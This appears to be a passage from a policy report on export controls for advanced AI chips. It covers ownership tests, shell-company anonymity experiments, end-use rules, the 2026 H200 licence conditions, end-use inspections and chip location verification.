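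The headquarters test probably gives the opposite answer. The Lisbon company has its head office in Portugal, its part-owner is in Singapore, and neither Chinese company holds a majority stake. BIS's May guidance does not explain how to choose an ultimate parent when no owner has a majority, but choosing a company that owns 35% of a 50% owner would be hard to justify.

Because the rule starts afresh at each layer, it restricts the Lisbon business even though the listed companies' combined economic share of it is only 25% (50% × 50%). If the larger one sold one percentage point to the Singaporean family, the listed stakes would total 49%, and neither the Singapore company nor the Lisbon business would be restricted. Both would remain unrestricted if the Singapore company then bought out the Portuguese founder, even though the listed companies' share of the Lisbon business would have risen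 to 49%.

The tests' results differ more for other ownership chains. The table assumes that the affiliates rule is in force and that each listing covers all items under the EAR.

| Who owns the Lisbon buyer | Headquarters test | 50% affiliates rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed Chinese companies, through the chain above | Probably no licence | Licence |
| The same chain after one sells a percentage point | Probably no licence | No automatic restriction, but a red flag |
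| An unlisted games company in Hangzhou, with 100% | Licence | No licence |
| A listed trading company in Dubai, with 100% | No licence | Licence |
| A listed Chinese company, with 100% | Licence | Licence |
| A Chinese citizen living in Lisbon, with 100% | No licence | No licence, unless that person is listed |

Only the middle column currently applies, because the affiliates rule is suspended. The company with the listed Dubai parent could buy the servers without a licence unless the seller knew they were for the parent. The games company's subsidiary would need a licence.

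The last row shows the difference between an ultimate parent, which in the headquarters test is a company, and a beneficial owner, who is a person. When someone owns a business directly, there is no parent company for the seller to find. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace beneficial owners as well, which might reveal that an owner is holding shares for a company in Shenzhen. If the owner is not, neither rule requires a licence because of that person's nationality.

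Neither test applies when a Chinese company's subsidiary in California buys chips for use there, because the headquarters requirement covers only destinations outside the United States and the affiliates rule covers only foreign companies. The subsidiary would need a licence to send the chips to its parent, but by then the original seller may have no part in the transaction.

### Why ownership is hard to prove

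The percentages in an ownership chart are only as reliable as the documents they came from. A seller might obtain the Lisbon company's share register, see the founder's name beside every share and still not know who owns the business, because the founder could be a nominee, who holds shares for somebody else under a private agreement. The register would then correctly name the legal owner but omit the beneficial owner. Nominees are legal in many places, and some agents who set up companies supply them as an ordinary service.

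A company can also control a customer without owning a large stake in it. A listed company might own 20% of a data centre, appoint most of its directors and lend it the money for its chips. The affiliates rule would not restrict the data centre, because the rule is based on ownership, not control. BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership as a red flag, so the seller must investigate further but has no fixed threshold to apply. ArentFox Schiff asked how BIS would decide a licence application if the agency could not determine the ownership percentages either, a question BIS did not resolve in its published answers.

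A customer's ownership can change after the seller checks it. Suppose the founder owns the whole Lisbon company when the servers arrive, then sells 60% of it to a company in Shenzhen a month later. The servers have not moved, and the seller's record is still accurate for the day of the check. A seller can ask for a contract clause requiring notice of any share sale, and can check again before the next order. But a buyer who planned the sale from the start is unlikely to give notice.

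### How easily an anonymous company can be bought

The checks described so far assume that somebody asked for identification when the company was set up. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this assumption in a field experiment that began around 2010. *Global Shell Games* describes how they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed.

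International standards require authorities to be able to find a company's real owners. In one study, researchers counted an agent's reply as compliant if it asked for a certified or notarised copy of a government photo identity document, usually a passport. A reply that asked for an ordinary scan counted as partly compliant. Two people coded each reply separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements.

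In 48% of their replies, agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. These percentages exclude the many agents who never answered. A customer writing to randomly chosen agents in the international sample would have needed about twelve attempts to be offered an untraceable company.

The researchers randomly varied the emails to see what made agents more careful. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions mentioned the identification rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. In the "corruption" version, the customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the "terrorism" version, the customer was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Lebanon, lived in Saudi Arabia and advised Muslim charities.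 The international sample gave these results, as shares of all emails sent:

| Version of the email | Emails | Company offered without any ID | Certified ID required | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Mentions the rules | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Mentions rules and penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
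| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

Agents were less likely to answer the apparent terrorist financier, but those who did answer were hardly stricter. One offered to keep that customer anonymous "for an extra $25". Agents who were told about the rules were no more likely to follow them. Findley and colleagues emphasise that offering a premium reduced the share of agents who demanded certified documents. But the share who offered a company without any identification also fell, so a fully anonymous company was no easier to get.

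American agents did badly. In a separate US sample, 77% never replied, but 41.5% of those who did required no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Tax havens did much better than rich countries. A later paper put the number of approaches needed at more than 25 in tax havens and about ten in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

The experiment counted offers made by email, and some agents might still have asked for a passport before completing the paperwork. The agents also had less to lose than a chip seller does, because many countries neither licensed nor audited them. In several of the countries that did regulate agents, nearly all asked for identification, so the experiment is better evidence against unsupervised checks than against checks in general. Even so, a buyer with $125 million to spend could easily email twelve agents, looking for one that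 would not ask. For the Texas server maker, a certificate of incorporation proves that a company exists but may prove nothing about who is behind it.

### Ownership records since the experiment

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020–21, after a decade of new transparency laws, and found no improvement (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). The share of enquiries that produced an offer without identification went from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of agents, so the apparent decline may not be real, but a large improvement would probably have shown up.

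Many governments set up registers of beneficial owners. Companies had to declare their owners, but in the early registers nobody checked the declarations. The UK register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Britain has since begun to require directors and owners to verify their identities. This should stop obviously false names, but a nominee with a genuine passport can still pass. In the European Union, the registers are often hard to access because the EU's highest court struck down general public access in 2022. A Texas company checking a customer in Lisbon may have to rely on whatever extract the customer sends it.

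The United States went further and dropped most of its reporting requirement. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies were supposed to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. The exemption became permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. FinCEN also said it would delete what Americans had already reported. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to file, and only about their non-American owners. Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, put the share of exempt companies at 99.9%.

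Chip sellers lost little directly because they never had access to the register, but investigators lost more. Smugglers find American front companies useful because these companies can buy chips domestically, where neither ownership test applies. An investigator who wants to know who owns such a company may now have to start with the agent who formed it, and in the experiment American agents were among the least likely to have asked who the owner was.

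### The case for and against the headquarters test

Because ownership records are so poor, there is a good case for a rule that needs as few of them as possible. The headquarters test requires only the location of the head office, which large companies usually print in their annual reports, while the affiliates rule requires ownership percentages at every layer. A buyer can hardly dispute where its head office is, though it can argue for months about whether its research has military uses. The test also applies to a new subsidiary from its first day, before a committee has listed it, and no owner can escape it by selling one percentage point.

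Supporters can add that the parent company's location matters whatever the subsidiary intends, because a parent can usually order its subsidiary to hand over computing power. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so even a well-meaning parent in China might be unable to refuse a government request for access.

However, the test is simple only for companies that are open about their ownership. It works well on the foreign subsidiary of a famous Chinese cloud company but poorly on a shell company with a nominee owner. Moving a firm's headquarters can also change the result, even if the founders and the product stay the same. The AI start-up Manus, which began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

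The more basic objection is that the test treats nationality as evidence of intent. The requirement applies to the Hangzhou games company's subsidiary even if it can prove that it only wants to run games, while the German engineering firm that secretly works for Chinese military intelligence passes. If the aim is to keep chips out of weapons programmes, as BIS argued in 2023, both results are wrong.

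The two cases look different if the aim is to slow Chinese AI as a whole. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort to limit the computing available to companies headquartered in China for advanced AI models, for civilian as well as military purposes. On that view, the test is right to flag the games company, because BIS wants to know where a company is headquartered, and only the engineering firm is a mistake. People who agree about what the test detects may therefore still disagree about the test because they disagree about the purpose of the controls.

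## Licences, banned uses and written promises

A German engineering firm that secretly works for Chinese military intelligence would pass every check on names and owners. To stop its order for servers, a government needs a rule about how the buyer will use them. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain several such rules, and the EU and Malaysia have their own. Most apply only when someone knows or suspects what the goods are for.

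### Who has to know what

Section 744.21 of the EAR restricts exports for military uses and users. Chips as powerful as the H100 already need a licence for China, so for exports there the section matters mainly for ordinary processors and computers. An exporter needs a licence to send these to China if it knows that the buyer intends them, even partly, for a military end use or a military end user. Military end use includes building an item into a weapon and using it to help develop, make, run or repair one. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police and any company whose work is meant to support military uses. A sale to an army hospital would probably need a licence even if the computer only stored X-rays. BIS also publishes a list of military end users, and the licence requirement applies to those companies regardless of what the exporter knows.

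Section 744.23 covers supercomputers and advanced-chip factories in China and other embargoed countries. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is room for about 400 large server racks. An H100 reaches 67 teraflops at 64 bits, so:

**H100s needed for a supercomputer = 100,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 1,493**

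That is 187 of the Texas company's eight-chip servers. A firm that sells only ordinary processors needs a licence if it knows they will go into such a machine in Shanghai, though it could sell the same processors to a Shanghai bank without a licence.

The section also requires a company to get a licence to supply listed chipmaking tools or materials to a Chinese chip factory if it can't tell whether the factory makes advanced chips. Sellers of these goods therefore can't avoid the requirement by not asking what the factory makes.

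Section 744.6 restricts people instead of goods. It applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organised under US law and to anyone in the United States. They need a licence to "support" weapons of mass destruction or, in China and certain other countries, military intelligence. Support includes servicing, financing or shipping goods, even if the goods have no American content. The requirement applies when the person knows that the work may assist the forbidden use. An American engineer in Lisbon who knowingly maintained Chinese-made servers for a Chinese military intelligence agency would need a licence, although the servers might not. BIS reads the section as covering some cloud services too.

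Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 is the EU's main "catch-all" clause for goods that are not on its control list. An exporter needs authorisation once its national authority has told it that the goods are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. If the exporter is aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. Member states can extend this duty to exporters who have grounds to suspect such a use.

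It is debatable how far the military part of Article 4 applies to China. The regulation counts embargoes based on a formal decision by the EU, the UN or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, but the EU's embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration. The article also covers only exports from the EU, so a German server maker could sell to the engineering firm without triggering it. The EAR would still apply to the American chips inside the servers.

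In July 2025 Malaysia announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips, or moving them through the country, needs a permit. The government based this on section 12 of its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, another catch-all. That section requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that unlisted goods will go to a restricted use. The announcement seems to require a permit for every shipment, although section 12 applies only when the company has such knowledge or suspicion. Neither covers remote use, such as a customer in Shenzhen running jobs on a server that stays in Malaysia.

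| Rule | Whose knowledge counts | What they must know or suspect |
|---|---|---|
| EAR § 744.21 | The exporter, unless BIS has named the customer | The item is at least partly for a military use or user |
| EAR § 744.23 | The exporter | The item is for a supercomputer or advanced-chip factory in an embargoed country; for some goods, not knowing is enough |
| EAR § 744.6 | The US person doing the work | The work may assist weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence |
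| EU Article 4 | The national authority, or the exporter | For the authority, that a banned use is possible; for the exporter, that the buyer intends one |
| Malaysia's permit rule | The exporter or shipper | Reasonable grounds to suspect a restricted use |

The European approach suits cases where a government has intelligence it cannot share, because the government only has to tell the exporter that a licence is needed. The American approach puts more of the work on sellers. Neither approach helps much if the engineering firm hides its secret from both governments and sellers.

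### What a licence adds

When a sale needs a licence regardless of what the seller knows, officials can ask questions before the goods leave. The applicant names the parties and describes the end use, and BIS can refer the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to respond. Disagreements go to a committee. The whole process should finish within 90 days, though this period can pause while the applicant answers questions.

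Officials can compare an application with secret intelligence and with other applications. For example, if three server makers submitted the same data-centre lease to support their licence applications, BIS would have all three copies.

Many licence applications include an end-user statement, in which the buyer describes its business and what it will do with the goods. On the standard American form, the buyer also promises not to resell the goods in breach of the licence, and to tell the exporter if its intentions change. For most licensed sales to China worth more than $50,000, the exporter must get a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce.

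BIS can attach conditions to its approval, such as a ban on resale or a limit on who may log in. The exporter must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them. If those parties are abroad, American officials may have no power to enforce the conditions.

Reviewing every shipment separately would be slow for a data centre that buys chips every month, so in October 2024 BIS opened "validated end user" status to data centres. An applicant submits details of its owners, customers and security, and agrees to inspections. If a committee from the four departments approves, suppliers can ship specified items there without a licence for each order. A single careful review may well catch more problems than many hurried ones. But the data centre's customers can change afterwards, so the safeguard depends on continued reporting and inspections. BIS can also withdraw the status for policy reasons.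 In 2025 it did so for the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, which had relied on the status to import American tools.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the fullest licence conditions for AI chips. It followed President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. Officials had previously reviewed applications for such sales under a presumption of denial. Under the new rule, they decide case by case if the chip was already on sale in the United States and the exporter makes a long list of certifications.

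The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can exchange data with its memory. It often limits how fast a chip can run a trained language model, because the chip must reread much of the model for each piece of text it produces.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Eligible |
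|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,830 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. AMD's chip is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, and BIS names it as an example in the rule, so the agency presumably set the limit with that chip in mind.

A volume cap limits how many chips can go to China:

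**Exports to China and Macau ≤ 50% of shipments to US customers for use in the United States**

BIS caps exports of a chip model to China at half of that model's US sales, counted from when it first went on sale in the United States. If US customers have bought 2 million H200s, Nvidia can send up to 1 million to China, and the cap rises with each further US sale. BIS measures both quantities in total processing performance (TPP), but because it compares sales of the same model, this amounts to counting chips. The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from them.

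Before any shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' performance, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. The rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first pass through the United States and incur a 25% duty, as ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

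The performance limits, the cap and the tests work even if the Chinese buyer lies about its plans, but the remaining conditions depend on what the buyer does. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for weapons of mass destruction, and that no military end user or Entity List company will get remote access. It must also describe the site's physical security and list any intended remote customers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

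If the buyer rents out computing, the conditions extend to the AI models its customers train. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer may not transfer a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to anyone the licence application did not disclose. It also may not give a barred party access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. Alibaba, for example, rents out computing and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. On a plain reading, it could not publish a model trained on licensed H200s without BIS's agreement. A company with a public chatbot would have a similar problem, since it could hardly tell whether a user was an army officer on a private phone.

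BIS expected the rule to bring 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application, including the list of remote customers.

### Who can verify the buyer's checks

BIS demands "rigorous" KYC checks by the Chinese recipient in its explanation of the rule, but the binding text requires only that the exporter obtain a description of the recipient's procedures and pass it on.

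Nvidia can read the description and ask about gaps, but it cannot see who logs in to a data centre run by Tencent, the Chinese internet company. The American laboratory tests chips and does not check customers. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. It can check the sales figures against Nvidia's books and screen the names of the remote customers. It would need account records from the recipient, or evidence from its own intelligence sources, to find out whether the list of customers is complete. Site visits in China require the Chinese government's cooperation, and an inspector who counts servers learns little about who is using them.

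Local law may prevent the recipient from handing over its records. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese cloud company that sent BIS its customer files could break that law, depending on how Chinese officials classified the request.

BIS required an outside auditor for the chips' performance but not for the customer checks, so in practice the recipient verifies its own compliance. The list of remote customers would also leave out a front company in Singapore whose Chinese owner hides behind a nominee. The company's use of the chips might still be illegal, but BIS would not have its name.

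### What the approvals show about government review

The first detailed figures on these licences came out in November 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Under the cap, exporters could ship all the approved chips only if American customers had bought at least 1.76 million chips of the same models. The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed relying on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales.

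*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, lists some of the approvals: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies accounted for over 30% of the chips and asked whether Commerce had done any serious security review. His percentage is right, since the four approvals add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. However, he described the chips as "shipped", while the figures are for chips approved.

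Two facts soften the criticism. The Pentagon added some of the recipients to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The list is also separate from the EAR's definition of a military end user, so a company can be on it and still qualify for a licence. The Commerce Department responded that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

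The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals.

The case that drew the most attention involved a company called New Matrix. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) reported it in the New York Times, in an article that a Turkish newspaper translated under the title *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*. When the reporters went to the company's registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, they found an empty grey shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been. New Matrix, which was 17 months old, was not listed in the building's directory, yet it had passed the Commerce Department's security review earlier in the year.

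Some later accounts were imprecise about what the department had approved. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* presents New Matrix as a buyer, whereas Swanson and colleagues reported that it had permission to build H200s into AI computers. A company that assembles servers is part of the supply chain and may never run a job on the chips, but it handles all of them and is therefore well placed to divert some.

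*爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), from a Taiwanese news site, gives the fullest account of New Matrix's owners outside the original New York Times report. Chinese company records connected the owners to a private equity fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for businesses tied to the fund. In September the New York Times had found a second approved company, Maginfra, whose registered office also seemed deserted. Analysts suspected Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. Neither company answered the newspaper's questions.

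An empty registered office does not prove fraud. Companies often register at one address and work at another, and BIS may have seen evidence of a real factory elsewhere. As of early November, prosecutors had charged nobody, and there was no public evidence that New Matrix's chips had gone to anyone who should not have them. A link to a blacklisted fund would not have disqualified New Matrix, because the 50% affiliates rule is suspended.

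Still, BIS would expect the Texas server maker to ask questions about an eleven-week-old reseller with a warehouse for an address. New Matrix had similar warning signs, which reporters found by visiting the address and reading public records. BIS either did not look or was satisfied for reasons it has not published, which is a reason not to treat a licence as proof that somebody has checked the customer thoroughly. Outsiders can seldom test this themselves, because BIS has not released a full list of the more than 20 Chinese companies that have passed the review. Commerce told the newspaper that it weighs the security risk of every application, had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025, and had hired more than 90 enforcement staff this year.

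The approvals may have had little effect so far. Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" chips had shipped, though Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. 彭 cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing to allow them in. On November 17, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to the Technopolis News article *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

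### How much a promise about use is worth

Even if BIS had visited every address and every buyer had told the truth, the statements would be weak evidence of how the chips will be used over their working lives, because purposes change. A company might buy servers to recommend videos and decide two years later to train a model for the navy. It could do so without moving any machines, and its original statement would have been true when it signed. The EAR treat such statements as continuing, so anyone who made one must tell BIS if a material fact or intention changes. A company that has decided to work secretly for the navy will not do this, though an honest one might.

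A large cluster also has no single purpose. Tencent might use its chips for games, advertising, chatbots and thousands of outside customers in the same week, so a truthful end-use statement would exclude very little. If Tencent received all 150,000 chips as H200s and even 1% of their time went to a military customer, that customer would have the equivalent of 1,500 chips running all year, about enough to count as a supercomputer under the EAR.

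Even a precise description of the work may not show whether it is military. Engineers use fluid simulations for airliners and for missiles, and a model that finds ships in satellite images can serve a port authority or a navy. Universities do both kinds of research, sometimes in the same laboratory. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, lists university purchases among the ways restricted Nvidia chips continue to reach China. A professor who buys servers for "materials science" may describe the project accurately and still help a weapons programme. Nvidia argues that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. This argument is less convincing for a research project that needs a few weeks of computing than for a weapon that needs spare parts for 20 years.

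A written promise is useful even when nobody can verify it in advance. If the Lisbon reseller says nothing about its customers and the servers turn up in Shenzhen, prosecutors have to establish what it knew. But if it signed a statement naming as its customer a German drug company that had never heard of it, the false statement can itself be a violation. A wilful violation of American export law carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Investigators can also compare the statement with bank transfers, shipping papers and, if they ever get them, login records.

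But liability only deters people within reach of the law. Under the January rule, the exporter certifies facts it learned from the Chinese recipient, so Nvidia could be held liable for a false certification if Tencent misled it. ArentFox Schiff lists this "certification risk" among the rule's drawbacks in the title of its analysis. American prosecutors would find it much harder to punish Tencent's staff in Shenzhen. BIS's main threat against Tencent is to cut off its supply of American technology, which a large business with years of investment in that technology has reason to fear. The owners of a 17-month-old company with an empty office would lose much less, and they could register another company.

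## Checking where the hardware went

Once the servers have left Texas, the most direct way to check what the buyer said is an on-site visit. BIS makes two kinds of visit, which it calls end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the buyer while BIS is considering an application, to see whether the business exists and could plausibly use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as declared.

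Pre-licence checks are rare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, lists 54. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one check for every 560 applications. An officer visiting New Matrix's registered address in Beijing would presumably have found the same empty building that reporters did.

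### What an inspector can see

Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, make most of the visits, and embassy trade staff or agents from the United States make the rest. At the data centre near Porto, an officer would ask for the invoice, find the servers, compare their serial numbers with the shipping records and ask who uses them. If any were missing, the officer would ask for the resale papers.

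The officer would not have time to open all 500 servers and would have to pick a sample. Suppose the reseller has sent 50 of the real machines to Shenzhen and put empty cases in their racks. An officer who tests 20 servers at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one fake. If only five machines have been replaced, the chance falls to about 19%, so a sample of this size would probably miss a small diversion.

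These odds hold only if the officer can recognise a fake. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, smugglers can pass an audit by showing non-working replica servers while the real chips run elsewhere. Reading the serial number on the case will not expose a replica, so the officer has to see the server switched on and get a response from the chip itself.

American officers have no right to search buildings abroad. They need the cooperation of the company they want to visit and at least the tolerance of the host government, which can delay a visit, send its own officials along or refuse. In China, officers arrange visits through the Ministry of Commerce under a 2004 understanding.

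BIS has little power over a foreign ministry, so in October 2022 it decided to pressure the companies instead. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the company on its Unverified List. After 60 more days, it starts moving the company to the Entity List. Suppliers cannot use licence exceptions for sales to a company on the Unverified List, and they must get a signed statement from the company before any sale that needs no licence. The policy had some effect, and in December 2022 BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after Chinese officials allowed the visits.

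When an officer gets in and reports an "unfavourable" result, BIS can refuse the licence, put the company on either list or open an investigation. But the result may only mean that the company kept poor records. According to a bill in Congress to send more officers abroad (reproduced on congress.wiki), failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake.

### Twelve officers and millions of chips

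BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, of which 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Its officers abroad made about 88% of the checks, or some 1,620. BIS had 11 of these officers in 2025 according to the summary of the same bill on congress.wiki, or 12 according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Each officer therefore averaged around 140 checks a year, or about three a week, often in several countries.

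The checks cover every kind of dual-use item, not just chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million processors from its newest generation, Blackwell, in roughly the same period. He counted two processors in each package, so that is about 3 million packages. If BIS had used all its post-shipment visits to check these packages, it would have made one visit for every 1,700 of them.

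That ratio exaggerates the problem. Many of the chips stayed in the United States, where BIS does not make these checks, and buyers install chips in data centres by the thousand. One visit to Porto would cover 4,000 chips. BIS could plausibly visit every large foreign site once a year, but it could not follow small lots through a chain of distributors. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Smuggling on that scale can happen through large sites or through distributors.

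In 2025, BIS asked to increase its officers abroad from 12 to 30. Its fiscal 2027 budget request is $450 million, up from $235 million the year before, and includes 40 more export control officers, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. If Congress funds all 40 and they work at the present pace, they could do about 5,600 more checks a year.

Money alone may not be enough. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 but that the agency had no long-term plan for the staff it needs. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covered controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments to check, recorded the results, rated companies' compliance and followed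 up on possible violations. The first weakness is probably the most serious, because BIS can check so few shipments that it depends heavily on choosing the right ones.

### The supercomputer visits of the 1990s

Congress has already tried requiring a visit for every machine. In 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the controls on selling fast computers to about 50 countries, including Russia, China and India. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure BIS dropped in 2006. Sales to military or weapons-related buyers in these countries needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, while sales to civilian buyers needed one only above 7,000. The seller had to work out which kind each buyer was.

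In early 1997, Russia's atomic energy minister announced that the country's nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American supercomputers. Silicon Graphics had sold four machines to one laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, and a reseller had supplied IBM computers to another, Arzamas-16. IBM's Russian subsidiary later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay an $8.5 million fine.

Congress responded in that year's defence bill. Exporters now had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and the Commerce Department had to visit each of those computers after delivery.

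GAO reported in 1998 that the visits could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and that some governments, including China's, had not allowed them. China agreed to visits that June. A US House committee wrote in 1999 that, under the terms of the agreement, Chinese officials would carry out the visits themselves, treat American requests as non-binding and allow no visits more than six months after a sale. A weapons laboratory could therefore have avoided a visit by waiting six months before using a computer.

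Meanwhile, ordinary computers were catching up with the threshold. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, with pictures of tanks and the boast that the US government classed it as a supercomputer. By 2000 a fast office PC could exceed 2,000 MTOPS. The law allowed the president to raise the threshold for advance notice, but at first only after a 180-day congressional review. The separate licensing threshold for civilian buyers rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 28,000 in August 2000 and 190,000 in January 2002.

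Any fixed speed limit would have had this problem, because manufacturers kept making processors faster and selling them widely. Buyers could also link many computers, each below the limit, into one powerful system. In December 2000, GAO cited this practice when it called the control system ineffective.

Today's threshold could run into the same problem. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, already exceeded a total processing performance of 4,800 when BIS set that limit in 2023. A law that required a visit for every chip above the limit would therefore require officers to inspect gaming PCs. But the largest AI models still need thousands of chips working together, often in one building, and a large data centre is easier to find than a desktop computer. The harder problem at large sites is finding out what the computers are used for. In the 1990s, an officer could inspect a supercomputer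 in Russia and still not know whether it was being used to model the weather or nuclear weapons.

### How a delay can limit a distance

Investigators can follow some shipments without a site visit. In 2025 American authorities were hiding tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a smuggling route, but investigators have to suspect the shipment first.

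Chip location verification would instead use the chip itself. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply took and checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an answer in advance.

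Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

**Greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond**

Suppose a server in Lisbon gets a reply from one of the Porto chips in 5 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 500 km away (2.5 milliseconds each way at 200 km per millisecond). It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 11,000 km from Lisbon, because a reply from there would take at least 110 milliseconds.

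The real distance is shorter than the limit calculated from the reply time, because cables bend, equipment along the way adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. These delays, and any the owner adds deliberately, make the estimate less precise, but they cannot make a distant chip look close because no signal travels faster than light. With several servers in different cities, each server's limit defines a circle around it, and the chip must be inside all of the circles.

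A slow reply proves much less. If the Porto chip took 120 milliseconds to reply, it might be in China, or it might be in Porto behind a congested network. The method also works less well near China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China by itself only if the reply arrived within about 1.5 milliseconds.

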